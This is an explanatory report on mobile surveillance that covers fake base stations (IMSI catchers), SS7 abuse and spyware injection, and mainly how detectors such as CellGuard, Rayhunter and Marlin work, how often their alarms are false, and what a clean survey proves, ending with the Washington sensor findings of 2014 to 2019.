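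In August 2026, a bipartisan House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space and network links in the United States (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared on internet routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. The investigators tie the carriers' US presence to the hack (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). The evidence shows a possible path, but traffic can cross a network without its owner taking part. In *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts say the accusation has no factual basis.

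### What an encrypted app still leaves visible

End-to-end encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt a message on the sender's device, and only the participants' devices hold the keys to read it. This protection therefore doesn't depend on the phone network, but it covers only what passes through the app.

| Information | Fake tower, phone pushed to 2G | Fake tower relaying 4G or 5G | Abuse of SS7 or Diameter | Intrusion into the operator |
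|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | Yes, mainly outgoing ones | No, unless there is a fault | Sometimes, by diverting the call | Yes, if the intruder reaches the systems that handle calls |
| Texts and one-time codes | Outgoing texts; incoming codes are harder to get | No, unless there is a fault | Yes, by diverting the text | Yes, if the intruder reaches the systems that handle texts |
| Connection metadata | Presence nearby, numbers dialled, servers contacted | Presence nearby, amount and timing of data | Location, usually to the nearest cell | Call records, past locations, servers contacted |
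| Contents of messages in the app | No | No | No | No |

An intruder in the operator's network may still learn that a phone connected to Signal's servers at 11 p.m. and how much data it sent. These details don't reveal the message or its recipient.

One-time codes are a weak point because many services send them as ordinary texts. EFF points out that an attacker who intercepts texts through SS7 could use the codes to get into bank accounts and medical records. The same method can threaten encrypted apps, which text a code to confirm that a new user owns a phone number. Spybusters' *CISA Warning* (2025), a post on a surveillance blog, describes attackers intercepting that code to register the target's account on their own device. The attacker could then receive new messages and pose as the target, but this wouldn't decrypt earlier messages. Signal and WhatsApp let users set a PIN that makes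 such a takeover harder.

### Delivering spyware by tampering with traffic

Spyware gets around end-to-end encryption by reading messages on the phone, before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. One way to install it, called network injection, is to alter the phone's web traffic so that the browser loads a malicious page without the owner tapping a link. An attacker could do this with a fake tower near the target or with equipment inside an operator's network.

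In the best-documented case, the interception happened inside a network, so nobody needed to be near the target. Marczak and colleagues at the Citizen Lab reported in *Predator in the Wires* (2023) that the target was Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician who planned to run for president. When he visited certain websites without HTTPS in August and September 2023, a device at the edge of Vodafone Egypt's network redirected his phone to a site that would install spyware called Predator. The researchers captured the attack code, traced the injection to equipment in Egypt and attributed it to the Egyptian government with high confidence.

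A fake tower may have been used against the Moroccan journalist Omar Radi. *Moroccan Journalist Targeted With Network Injection Attacks Using NSO Group's Tools*, published by Amnesty International in 2020, describes traces on Radi's phone showing that the browser had been redirected to sites Amnesty linked to Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Amnesty thought the redirection could have come from a fake tower or from equipment at the mobile operator, but couldn't tell which. Morocco's government rejected the findings. The evidence is strong for the redirection but only circumstantial for a device near Radi.

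Companies have offered equipment for infecting phones at close range. Amnesty's 2023 research on Intellexa, the group of companies behind Predator, describes marketing material for Triton, a product designed to infect Samsung phones using an IMSI catcher that forced them down to 2G. The material advertised Triton to governments, but it does not show that any customer used it successfully.

According to *It is dangerously easy to hack the world's phones* (2024), an article in The Economist, Briggs also described attempts in the filing to deliver spyware to phones in the United States, steal location data, and monitor calls and texts. These allegations concern the signalling networks, so they aren't evidence of spyware delivered by a nearby fake tower.

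## How fake base stations are detected

An active IMSI catcher has to transmit, so anyone in range with a suitable receiver can record its signals. Telling them apart from an operator's is harder. Manufacturers keep details of their products secret, so researchers have worked out what to look for mostly from leaked manuals, court records and devices they built themselves. Each sign they look for also has harmless causes.

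### Clues and their harmless causes

A portable IMSI catcher may transmit for only a few hours, so its cell often won't appear in a database of known cells. A detector can therefore treat an unlisted cell as suspicious, but this check is less reliable when the database is incomplete or out of date. *Catch You Cause I Can* (Arnold, Hollick and Classen, 2024) compared two open databases with the one Apple builds from its customers' phones. Each open database lacked more than a fifth of the cells in Apple's, and about 72 percent of the entries in one of them, OpenCelliD, seemed to be out of service. Apple's database takes several days to list a new cell, so a newly built tower looks suspicious at first, as does a truck-mounted cell that an operator brings to a stadium for a match. A fake cell that copies a real cell's identity passes this check, but a detector may still notice that the database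 places the real cell far away.

The fake cell's broadcasts may also differ from those of its neighbors, either because the attacker copied them imperfectly or because an unusual value makes phones register again. In *SeaGlass*, Ney, Smith and colleagues (2017) recorded 22 broadcast settings in Seattle and found that 14 of them depended strongly on the operator, so a cell with the wrong values would stand out. But legitimate cells can also look unusual when operators make mistakes or reorganize their networks. EFF notes that incomplete broadcast information might come from a misconfigured tower, although it has seen such broadcasts only in suspicious circumstances. SRLabs, a German security firm, similarly cautions in *IMSI Catcher Score*, the documentation for its detection app, that a cell switching to weaker encryption may not be fake. An order to move to 2G is suspicious in the United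 States, where operators have shut 2G down, but can be routine where 2G still runs.

Fake towers often use a strong signal to attract phones. Arnold and colleagues set their alarm threshold at a level that a phone would normally measure only right next to a tower, so standing next to a real tower can trigger a false alarm. A signal in an unexpected place can also be suspicious, but real signals can turn up there too, because radio waves travel far over water and bounce off buildings. In Milwaukee, Ney and colleagues picked up base stations more than 100 km away across Lake Michigan.

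An identity request is a poor clue by itself because genuine networks also send one when they lose track of a phone's temporary identifier. Cooper Quintin, who helped develop EFF's detector, Rayhunter, said in 404 Media's *How to Detect Phone Spying Tech (with Cooper Quintin)* that alerting users to every request had caused many false positives. What follows the request is more informative, because a genuine network goes on to authenticate the phone, which an IMSI catcher normally can't do. But a genuine connection can fail partway through because of poor reception, which Arnold and colleagues thought might explain a few failures they saw in the field.

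Poor reception is a less likely explanation when many phones have the same trouble at once. Tucker, Bennett and colleagues, in *Detecting IMSI-Catchers by Characterizing Identity Exposing Messages in Cellular Traffic* (2025), count messages that either request the IMSI or make a phone discard its temporary identifier, so that it sends the IMSI next time. Operators of genuine networks try to keep these messages rare, so an excess can point to a fake base station. But a fault that wiped an operator's record of temporary identifiers could also produce a burst of them. On a quiet cell, a few could look like an excess by chance, since two such messages among five connections in a minute make 40 percent.

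The last clue is the radio hardware. The commercial device that Oh and colleagues examined could transmit only on a 5 MHz channel, while 4G cells can use up to 20 MHz. A cheap radio may also drift in frequency, and a transmitter in a moving car produces a slight Doppler shift. But operators also use narrow channels, new equipment changes a tower's radio characteristics, and a moving detector measures a Doppler shift from every tower.

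Several irregularities in one cell at the same time are much stronger evidence of a fake base station than any one of them alone. Tucker and colleagues point out that two earlier field campaigns, each lasting months, often found single irregularities but never several together.

### Where to put the detector

| Vantage point | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A phone or hotspot | Control messages between its own modem and the tower, including identity requests and refusals | Messages to other phones; cells that its modem doesn't choose |
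| Sensors across a city | Which cells broadcast, where and for how long; signs that a transmitter has moved | Short transmissions when no sensor is nearby; most of what a tower sends to individual phones |
| A fixed receiver at a site | Changes from the site's normal pattern; with suitable equipment, unencrypted messages to all phones nearby | Frequencies it isn't tuned to; the position of a transmitter, if there is only one receiver |
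| The operator's network data | The true positions and settings of its own towers; phones that disappear and register again | Messages between a fake tower and a phone; other operators' customers |

None of these methods can detect a passive IMSI catcher. Operators have the best information about what is normal on their networks, but Ney and colleagues note that US operators treat their tower positions as proprietary. The researchers also chose not to depend on operators because many have close ties to governments.

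### Phones and hotspots

Arnold and colleagues built CellGuard, an iPhone app that analyzes messages between the phone's modem and its operating system. Apple doesn't let ordinary apps read these messages, so the owner of an unmodified iPhone has to export a diagnostic log, which CellGuard checks afterwards. CellGuard can give live warnings only on a jailbroken phone, one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions.

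CellGuard gives each cell up to 100 points:

- 30 if the network has not rejected the phone in a way that suggests failed authentication
- 20 if the cell is in Apple's database
- 20 if the cell's listed position is plausible
- 20 if its signal isn't unusually strong
- 8 if its channel and local cell number match the database
- 2 if it uses a wide channel

A cell with at least 95 points is "trusted", one with 50 to 94 is "anomalous", and one below 50 is "suspicious".

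Researchers carried five iPhones through six European countries, and CellGuard rated 187 of 11,813 base stations (1.6 percent) anomalous and none suspicious. The usual reasons were a cell missing from Apple's database or an error in the phone's own location, which can reach tens of kilometers at high speed. The researchers presumed that most of the unlisted cells were harmless, but they would have had to inspect the sites to confirm this.

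The lack of suspicious cells is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cell has to fail at least three checks to be labeled suspicious. A cell that fails the most heavily weighted check and one of the 20-point checks still has 50 points. In the laboratory, the researchers got a fake cell past the check against Apple's database by copying the identity of a real cell nearby, but CellGuard could still detect the fake because authentication failed.

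CellGuard's developers acknowledge that nobody could distinguish a perfect fake from a real tower, so the app relies on the difficulties attackers face. CellGuard's *Device Support* explains that a second phone is an imperfect sensor because it may choose different cells from the owner's main phone and miss an attack aimed at that phone. *Recent Advancements in Detecting Cellular Attacks with CellGuard* (Lange, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) describes added support for Apple's C1 and C1X modem chips and more alerts about suspicious activity.

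Rayhunter runs on a separate mobile hotspot, which Quintin said costs $10 to $20 second-hand. It analyzes control messages between the hotspot and the tower, but not the user's web traffic. When a message matches one of its rules, a green line on the screen turns red, and the user can send the recording to an expert. The rules cover suspicious identity requests, downgrades to 2G and towers that turn encryption off. Cape, a US mobile carrier, helped EFF test Rayhunter against a commercial IMSI catcher, and Rayhunter detected every attack the device ran. Oh and colleagues later found gaps in all seven detectors they tested.

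In September 2025, EFF described the field reports it was most confident in. Several rules had triggered for a user at a cruise port in the Turks and Caicos Islands. In Chicago and New York, the rule for an IMSI sent without authentication had triggered repeatedly for a couple of hours, then stopped. EFF was fairly confident that IMSI catchers had caused the US alerts but had no other evidence. Quintin told 404 Media that even a recording that leaves little doubt that an IMSI catcher was present doesn't show who ran it or why.

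Gizmodo reported that WIRED journalists carried phones with EFF's software at the 2024 Democratic National Convention and found evidence that someone may have used an IMSI catcher.

EFF found no IMSI catchers in reports from dozens of US protests, including the "No Kings" demonstrations and others in Washington and Los Angeles. EFF cautions that its volunteers may not have been at the right protests, or that its detection rules may not recognize the methods US police use. It also suggests that police might not use the devices there because some courts require a warrant, the equipment is expensive, and license plate readers or purchased location data may be easier ways to find out who attended. The results are useful evidence against the idea that IMSI catchers are at every protest, but they can't show how often anyone uses the devices elsewhere because volunteers choose where to go.

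### Sensors in ride-share cars

In spring 2016, Ney and colleagues put sensors in 15 ride-share cars, nine in Seattle and six in Milwaukee, for about two months in each city. Each sensor cost about $500 and contained a 2G modem that scanned every ten seconds, a GPS receiver and an Android phone that served as bait. The sensors made about two million scans, and the cars covered almost all of both cities. Within 12 days the team had recorded 80 percent of the base stations found in the study, which gave them a picture of the normal network.

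For each base station, the researchers estimated the position, height and power that best explained the signal strengths the cars had measured. If an IMSI catcher in another location was copying a base station's identity, some measurements should fit that estimate badly. In Seattle, 13 of 1,137 base stations had such measurements. The researchers classed six as clear false positives and thought IMSI catchers were unlikely to explain the other seven, because they found no other evidence of them.

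They also added an artificial measurement to each of 100 base stations, as if a copy had been transmitting 4 km away. The method flagged 53 of these, along with 13 that they hadn't altered. The 20 percent false positive rate they report is the share of alarms that were false (13 of 66). The method wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of unaltered base stations.

Other checks found two anomalies that the researchers couldn't explain. Near Seattle-Tacoma airport, one base station broadcast four values that no other base station used, but only in a single scan, and it looked normal before and after. South of Seattle, another base station appeared on six channels over two months, while 96 percent of base stations used only one. Five of the six channels appeared only next to a US Citizenship and Immigration Services building. That pattern would fit a stationary IMSI catcher inside the building,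 but the researchers had no confirmation, and the bait phones recorded nothing suspicious in either city.

A simulation estimated the chance that a car would have been within range of an IMSI catcher operating at a random place and time. For a device that ran for an hour, the chance was 24 percent in Seattle and 9 percent in Milwaukee. Doubling the number of cars raised these figures to 36 and 16 percent. For a device that ran for more than 12 hours in Seattle, the chance was over 68 percent.

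Ney and colleagues conclude that their system would detect IMSI catchers if people used them regularly. Milwaukee police used one about ten times a month from 2011 to 2015, which allows a rough check. At that rate, they would have used it about 18 times during the study. If each use lasted an hour, the chance that a car came within range at least once would be 1 − 0.91¹⁸, or about 82 percent. But the system could miss an IMSI catcher even with a car in range, and its modems scanned only 2G, so their conclusion seems somewhat optimistic.

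### A receiver across from a courthouse

Marlin, a system from Tucker and colleagues, measures what towers send to all the phones around it. The researchers found 53 messages in the standards for 2G to non-standalone 5G that can expose an IMSI. Marlin records a frequency for a minute, moves to the next one, and calculates the share of connections that contain at least one of these messages. It doesn't record the phones' replies, so it collects no IMSIs.

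More than 400 hours of recordings from the United States and Europe were used to determine the normal share. The median was between 2 and 3 percent on 4G, and about 6 percent on the one 2G tower measured. The share stayed low during a football game with more than 90,000 spectators, in a rural area, and beside airport runways, where many phones reconnect at once after landing. Homemade IMSI catchers in a shielded enclosure had a share of 100 percent.

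The researchers then spent two hours in a coffee shop across from a courthouse where a prominent public figure was due to appear. On one 4G frequency, the share repeatedly rose to around 40 percent, and the median for the event was 28.6 percent. When they returned on an ordinary day, the median was 1.3 percent and no measurement exceeded 10 percent. According to news reports, the public figure arrived at about the time of the spikes.

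A statistical test comparing the courthouse data with each of seven normal recordings gave p-values below 0.0001, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test treats each measurement as independent, and neighboring spikes probably had the same cause, so these p-values overstate the certainty. The test also can't identify the cause.

The suspicious cell broadcast the same identity as a genuine cell that the researchers later found there, so an IMSI catcher may have been copying the genuine cell, or the genuine cell may have had a fault. Tucker and colleagues argue that the tower wasn't overloaded, because the reasons it gave for refusing phones make them discard their temporary identifiers, and the standard reason for congestion doesn't. The low figures at the football game also suggest that it wasn't overloaded. The researchers reported their findings to national law enforcement,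 which thanked them but didn't confirm the findings. An IMSI catcher seems the most likely explanation, but a less common network fault is still possible.

The suspicious cell's broadcasts looked normal, so detectors that check only broadcasts would have missed it. Marlin can also detect an attack that uses no fake cell. With the operator's permission, other researchers transmitted over phones' messages to a genuine base station, and Marlin recorded the identity requests that the station then sent.

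### What operators can add

A phone that has just left an IMSI catcher registers again with its real network, sometimes naming an area it couldn't plausibly have come from. Operators can look for these registrations. They can also measure how long authentication takes, because an attacker who relays the messages adds a delay. Phones also send operators reports on the signals of nearby cells, which can include cells that the operator didn't build.

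CISA's *Location Detection of Rogue* summarizes a US government project that tried to combine operator data with outside sensors. To justify the project, CISA cited DHS pilot tests that had found suspicious signals near the White House. Researchers from the University of Washington and staff from T-Mobile collected network logs and sensor data in places with earlier suspicious activity. In laboratory tests, they could distinguish normal from potentially malicious traffic. They also produced an initial algorithm, which still needed validation.

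In China, Baidu's phone security app included FBS-Radar, a system that found SMS blasters with operators' help and passed their locations to police. FBS-Radar depends on people receiving a text, so it can't find a device that only collects identities.

### Finding the transmitter

An alarm narrows the search only to the detector's range. Ney and colleagues' sensors had a median range of 1.3 km, which leaves about 5 square kilometers to search. Searchers can narrow the area further by measuring at many points and looking for where the signal gets stronger, but walls, hills and changes in transmitter power can mislead them.

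Direction finding uses an antenna that is more sensitive in one direction, or compares the signal arriving at several antennas. A searcher measures the signal's direction from two places and draws a line on a map from each. The transmitter should be near where the lines cross. An error of 5 degrees at a distance of 500 meters moves the line by about 44 meters, so the searcher goes closer and measures again. Reflections from buildings can give a false direction, which more measurements help to reveal.

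Arrival times require several receivers at known positions with synchronized clocks. If a signal reaches receiver A later than receiver B by a time Δt, then

*d*A − *d*B = *c*Δt,

where *d*A and *d*B are the distances from the transmitter to each receiver and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 meters per microsecond. All the points that fit this difference lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third receiver gives a second hyperbola, and the transmitter is where the two cross. If they cross twice, a fourth receiver can show which point is right. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the distance difference by 30 meters, and reflections add further errors by lengthening the signal's path.

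A single team can do direction finding, but only if the device keeps transmitting while the team moves. Comparing arrival times can locate a brief transmission, even from a moving car, if enough receivers are already running. This method is therefore better suited to a permanently monitored site.

Someone then has to find the source of the suspicious signal. Quintin's earlier detector, Crocodile Hunter, mapped cells so that its user could track down the unusual ones. An established 200-foot tower was probably misconfigured, while a signal from the back of an unmarked truck would be much stronger evidence of a fake base station. Crocodile Hunter needed at least $1,000 of radio equipment and an expert to interpret the results, so EFF replaced it with Rayhunter. Rayhunter is easier to use but can't yet locate a transmitter, though Quintin said the team was trying to add this.

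## How far a detector's alarm can be trusted

A detector can miss a fake base station or flag a genuine tower. Researchers have mostly measured these errors using fake base stations they built themselves, because commercial ones are expensive and legally restricted. A detector that does well in such a test may still miss a device that behaves differently.

### What Devilray tested

Oh and colleagues built Devilray, a fake 4G base station with adjustable behavior, to give detectors a harder test. They started from the commercial device they had examined and added other behaviors that the 4G standards allow. To decide which parts of the standards mattered, they reviewed 22 detection systems and listed ten kinds of clue these systems look for.

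Devilray first surveys the real cells nearby. It has 32 ways to set up its own cell, 3 ways to draw phones to it and 27 things it can do with the phones that connect, which gives 32 × 3 × 27 = 2,592 configurations. The researchers started with about 55,000 combinations. A program removed some 46,000 that broke the standards or didn't work, and the researchers grouped together those among the rest that differed only slightly. They then ran all 2,592 against phones and confirmed that each worked.

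Testing every detector against every configuration would have taken too long, so the researchers tested six detectors against ten chosen configurations and the seventh, Marlin, separately. PHOENIX looks for known attack sequences in a phone's messages, and EAGLE Security is an Android app that scores cells. FBSDetector is a machine-learning system that Mubasshir, Karim and Bertino presented in *Gotta Detect 'Em All* (2024).

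| Detector | Commercial device | Devilray |
|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX | Detected | Missed 3 of 10 configurations |
| Rayhunter | Detected | Missed 1 of the 4 it could be tested on |
| CellGuard | Rated suspicious | Rated 7 of 10 anomalous and 3 trusted |
| Crocodile Hunter | Missed | Missed 6 of 10 |
| EAGLE Security | Missed | Rated 6 of 10 trusted |
| FBSDetector | Detected in 95.6% of trials | Detected in 9% to 97% of trials, depending on the configuration |
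| Marlin | Not tested | Couldn't distinguish one configuration from normal traffic |

The FBSDetector figures are for its analysis of messages between the phone and the core network. None of the ten configurations evaded all six detectors tested against them.

The gaps had three main causes. Some detectors assumed that an attacker would always send certain messages in a certain order, although the standards allow others. Some relied on databases of known cells, which were incomplete or didn't respond. Crocodile Hunter treated a failed lookup as harmless. EAGLE Security's database didn't include the operator code used in the experiment, so part of its poor result may be specific to that test. Others used thresholds that some configurations didn't reach. Even the commercial device passed CellGuard's threshold for "suspicious" by only one point.

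Marlin's developers argue that an IMSI catcher can't avoid sending messages that expose identities. That still seems right, but Marlin needs a threshold for how many such messages are too many, and Devilray could stay within the normal range. Tucker, Bennett and Traynor worked on both systems, so they helped find a weakness in their own detector.

The results don't show how often these detectors fail in the field. The researchers chose configurations relevant to what each detector looks for, and nobody knows how often attackers use those configurations. The study also covered only 4G, one commercial device and publicly available detectors. Testing other configurations could reveal further gaps.

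### Why Rayhunter could pass one test and fail another

EFF has said that its confidence in Rayhunter comes mainly from the test in which the tool detected every attack by a commercial IMSI catcher. Rayhunter also detected every attack by the commercial device that Oh and colleagues tested. But it missed one of the four Devilray configurations they tried, because that configuration obtained phones' identities in a way that Rayhunter's rules didn't cover.

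These findings are compatible. A test against one commercial device shows that a detector recognizes what that device does, but another product, or a later version of the same one, might behave differently. EFF had acknowledged that Rayhunter could be missing things.

The Devilray test of Rayhunter covered only one of the three ways of drawing in phones, because the hotspot couldn't get a data connection where the researchers worked. They expected the same results from the other two because Rayhunter examines the messages that come after a phone has been drawn in.

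EFF asked the researchers for Devilray, and they shared it so that EFF could test and improve Rayhunter. A later release may therefore have closed the gap in the version the researchers tested.

### The cost of catching more

Oh and colleagues tried to improve FBSDetector by retraining it on Devilray attacks it had missed. The detector has one model for messages between the phone and the core network and another for messages between the phone and the tower. The researchers retrained both, then tested them on attacks that drew in phones by a method not used in the retraining.

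| FBSDetector model | Attacks detected, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and core network | 27% → 63.3% | 4.7% → 8.8% |
| Phone and tower | 50.8% → 95.8% | 1.4% → 5.3% |

Both models detected far more attacks but also wrongly flagged more harmless traffic. After the researchers retrained the core-network model on the configuration where it had performed worst, it wrongly flagged 15 percent of harmless samples.

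Running several detectors and responding to an alarm from any of them has a similar drawback. Together, the seven detectors covered every configuration tested, but the combination would raise at least as many false alarms as the detector that raises the most. If three detectors each wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of harmless samples, independently of one another, they would together flag about 15 percent (1 − 0.947³).

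### Why most alarms can be false

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on its false positive rate. A false positive rate of 5.3 percent therefore doesn't mean that 94.7 percent of alarms are real.

Suppose that a detector with the retrained tower model's rates checks 1,000 harmless samples of traffic in a day, plus one from a real attack. It will flag about 53 of the harmless samples, and it has a 95.8 percent chance of flagging the attack. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

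0.958 ÷ (0.958 + 53) ≈ 1.8 percent.

With the original model's rates, the detector would raise only 14 false alarms but would miss the attack about half the time. The chance that an alarm was real would be 0.508 ÷ (0.508 + 14), or 3.5 percent. Retraining made the detector much better at catching attacks but halved the chance that an alarm was real.

People often overlook this effect, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick.

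Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that looks for intruders on computer networks. In an example with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit such systems. People also stop responding to a device whose alarms are usually false. Studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

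How often IMSI catchers are used is unknown, and it probably varies a lot from place to place. EFF cites a report that police in Fontana, California, used theirs more than 300 times in two years, or about three times a week across the city. One attack a day at a single building would be far more frequent than that. If an attack came once in 30 days, the example detector would raise about 1,600 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm would have a 0.06 percent chance of being real. If there were one attack for every 100 harmless samples, perhaps at an especially attractive target, the chance would be 15 percent.

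FBSDetector's trials show the same effect. Mubasshir and colleagues ran their phone app for 24 hours in a laboratory while launching more than 100 attacks. The app raised six false alarms, a small share of the total. On a day without attacks, those six would have been the only alarms.

The researchers also used the app in daily life for seven days, in two countries, and it raised two alarms. They argue that this is a good result even if both were false, and it suggests that false alarms are rarer outside the laboratory. But they could not tell whether either alarm was real.

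The 1.8 percent figure is an illustration and could be too pessimistic for a continuously monitored site, because false alarms don't occur at random. A misconfigured tower may trigger the same alarm every day, and once the site's staff have identified the tower, they can discount that alarm. Over time, the remaining alarms would be fewer and more informative.

### What independent confirmation adds

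An alarm is more credible if a second detector agrees with the first, but how much more credible depends on whether both could be wrong for the same reason. The table continues the example of 1,000 harmless samples and one attack, and uses the same rates for every detector.

| Evidence | False alarms left | Chance of still catching the attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 53 | 95.8% | 1.8% |
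| Two detectors agree, with independent errors | 2.8 | 91.8% | 25% |
| Three detectors agree, with independent errors | 0.15 | 87.9% | 86% |
| Two detectors agree, but half of the first one's false alarms also trigger the second | 28 | 91.8% | 3.2% |

The last row is probably closer to what happens when two people in the same street run the same software. A network fault would affect both detectors, so the second alarm would add little evidence. EFF's *Heuristics*, a guide to Rayhunter's rules, describes a false alarm that Rayhunter sometimes raises on a plane coming in to land, probably because the device has been out of contact and is passing over towers that can't reach its home network. Several Rayhunters on that plane could all raise it.

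Other kinds of evidence can better confirm an alarm. The network operator can check whether it had a fault or a temporary cell in the area. A receiver can measure where a signal comes from without relying on the content of its messages. Repeating the measurement on an ordinary day can show whether the anomaly is permanent at that location.

Different clues from one detector can also make an alarm more trustworthy. EFF treats incomplete broadcasts as a strong sign of an attack if the same cell has made a suspicious identity request.

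Confirming an alarm takes time, and a portable device may be gone by then. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, which studies the same problem in computer security, notes that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. At a building, staff could immediately save the recording and switch off sensitive phones, since both take little effort, and call a search team only if other evidence supports the alarm.

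### From an anomaly to a named operator

An alarm can justify an investigation, but each further claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Something unusual happened | A recording with its time, place and detector version | Whether the cause was a network fault or poor reception |
| A fake base station was probably active | Several irregularities in one cell, independent measurements, and no fault or new cell that would explain them | Where the transmitter was |
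| A particular transmitter was the source | Measurements that lead to one place, and confirmation that no operator owns the equipment there | What the equipment was for |
| The transmitter was an IMSI catcher | The device itself, with its software and logs | Who was using it |
| A particular person or organization ran it | Purchase records, control data, witnesses or an admission | Who gave the orders |

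Someone who sees an alert should first preserve the recording. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, EFF asks users to send it with the date, place, device model and Rayhunter version, and EFF's manual describes an optional setting that attaches locations. EFF strongly advises against publishing the recording because it can contain the user's own IMSI and the identities of nearby towers. However, publishing lets other people check the findings, and the user who recorded suspicious activity at the Turks and Caicos cruise port put the files online for that purpose.

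The alerts in Chicago and New York fall between the first two rows of the table, because EFF had no second source of evidence. The courthouse case is firmly in the second row, because Tucker and colleagues could compare the event with an ordinary day. They had also chosen the event because they thought it might attract an IMSI catcher, which makes a real one more likely there than at a random place and time. They didn't locate a transmitter, so the case can't go past the second row.

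Oh and colleagues think better detection could help investigators locate and confiscate the device. A receiver that monitors many kinds of clue could record the frequency, the cell's claimed identity and the type of attack. Investigators would still need legal authority to enter a building or stop a car, and would have to arrive before the device moved or shut down.

Investigators can learn much more from a seized device than from its signals. The commercial device the researchers examined stored the IMSIs it had captured, so investigators could use its logs to find out whose phones it had reached. But its user could control it remotely through an Android app, so finding it in a car or an empty room wouldn't necessarily identify that person. Its make would also be weak evidence of who used it, because manufacturers sell to more than one customer.

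The same recorded signals could come from a foreign spy, a domestic agency or a technician's mistake. For example, one of Rayhunter's rules looks for a network that appears to have authenticated the phone but leaves its signalling unencrypted. According to EFF, an attacker might have obtained the phone's authentication data through SS7, a government might be working with the network operator, or the operator might have turned encryption off.

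Some IMSI catcher operators have legal authority. EFF reports that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, uses the devices and has renewed its contracts for them. A security team that locates a device outside its building may therefore have found a police operation unrelated to the building.

### What a clean survey proves

A survey that finds nothing is evidence only that no active IMSI catcher was in range during the survey, using a frequency the team was monitoring and behaving in a way its detectors recognize. It provides no evidence about passive devices, which don't transmit.

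Suppose that a security team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an active IMSI catcher is operating near its building. If its survey would detect such a device with probability *d*, and the team correctly dismisses any false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to

0.1 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − 0.1*d*).

If there is a 10 percent chance that a device is present before a survey, and the survey raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent with a detection probability of 95.8 percent, but only to 5.2 percent with a detection probability of 50.8 percent. If the survey would detect a device just 10 percent of the time, because it is short or covers few frequencies, the chance is still 9.1 percent, so the team has learned almost nothing.

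Coverage can be low even with good equipment. Marlin switches between frequencies, so it can miss a short transmission. Tucker and colleagues estimated that monitoring every frequency at once would take dozens of radios costing thousands of dollars, as well as a lot of computing power. A team with a smaller budget has to focus on the frequencies that phones use most, which the operator of an IMSI catcher also has reason to use.

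A useless detector can also be correct almost every time it raises no alarm. In the example with 1,000 harmless samples and one attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Axelsson found that when computer intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate. A long quiet period is therefore a poor reason to trust a detector. The team needs to know how the detector performs against test devices that behave in different ways.

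Repeated surveys are more informative than a single one. If an IMSI catcher were present on 9.5 percent of days, 30 surveys on randomly chosen days would have a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once, assuming a survey always detects a device that is there. Thirty clean surveys would therefore be good evidence that a device is present less often than that. With a detection rate of 50.8 percent, the same 30 surveys could rule out only a device that was present on about 19 percent of days or more. In either case, clean surveys would not exclude a single visit on an important day, such as the day of a board meeting.

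The lack of Rayhunter alerts at US protests can't be used to set a limit of this kind. EFF estimates that people have installed Rayhunter on thousands of devices, but the software doesn't report back, so nobody knows how many hours it has run or where.

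## Washington, 2017 to 2019: the sensors, the letters and the reported attribution to Israel

The best-known alarms from IMSI catcher detectors came from Washington. In 2017 DHS tried out sensors there and picked up suspicious signals, some near the White House. It described the signals in letters that are now public. In 2019 Politico, citing three unnamed former officials, reported that the US government had concluded Israel was most likely responsible.

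### Private surveys before the pilot

In September 2014, Les Goldsmith, who ran the technology company ESD America, and Aaron Turner, who ran the mobile security company Integricell, drove around Washington with a phone they were selling, the CryptoPhone. It checked for three signs of an IMSI catcher: a move from 3G to 2G, a connection without encryption, and a tower that didn't list neighboring towers. The Washington Post's *Tech firm tries to pull back curtain on surveillance efforts in Washington* (2014) reported that they had found signs of as many as 18 IMSI catchers in less than two days, at locations including the White House, the Capitol, foreign embassies and a cluster of federal contractors near Dulles airport.

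Reporters rode with Turner for 90 minutes. The phones often showed one or two of the signs but never all three at once. Adrian Dabrowski, who had just co-written a paper on detecting IMSI catchers, told the newspaper that all three would very probably mean a real device. One or two signs are much weaker evidence, especially in 2014, when American phones could still drop to a genuine 2G network. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said he would bet money that governments were spying in Washington, but didn't know whether a $3,000 device could detect it.

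Goldsmith and Turner also had a commercial interest in the result. They hoped to sell CryptoPhones at $3,500 each to companies worried about industrial espionage, and ESD America sold IMSI catchers to governments outside the United States. *US suspects cellphone spying devices in DC* (Bajak, 2018), an Associated Press story, reported that the survey was partly an attempt to drum up business. Selling both kinds of equipment would have taught the company how IMSI catchers behave, but it also gave it a reason to overcount them. Goldsmith acknowledged that the CryptoPhone couldn't easily show who was running an IMSI catcher.

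New America, a think tank with no commercial interest in the findings, later used open-source tools to search Washington for IMSI catchers and published its results in July 2017. Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist at Princeton, called them inconclusive in testimony printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Bolstering Data Privacy and Mobile Security* (2018).

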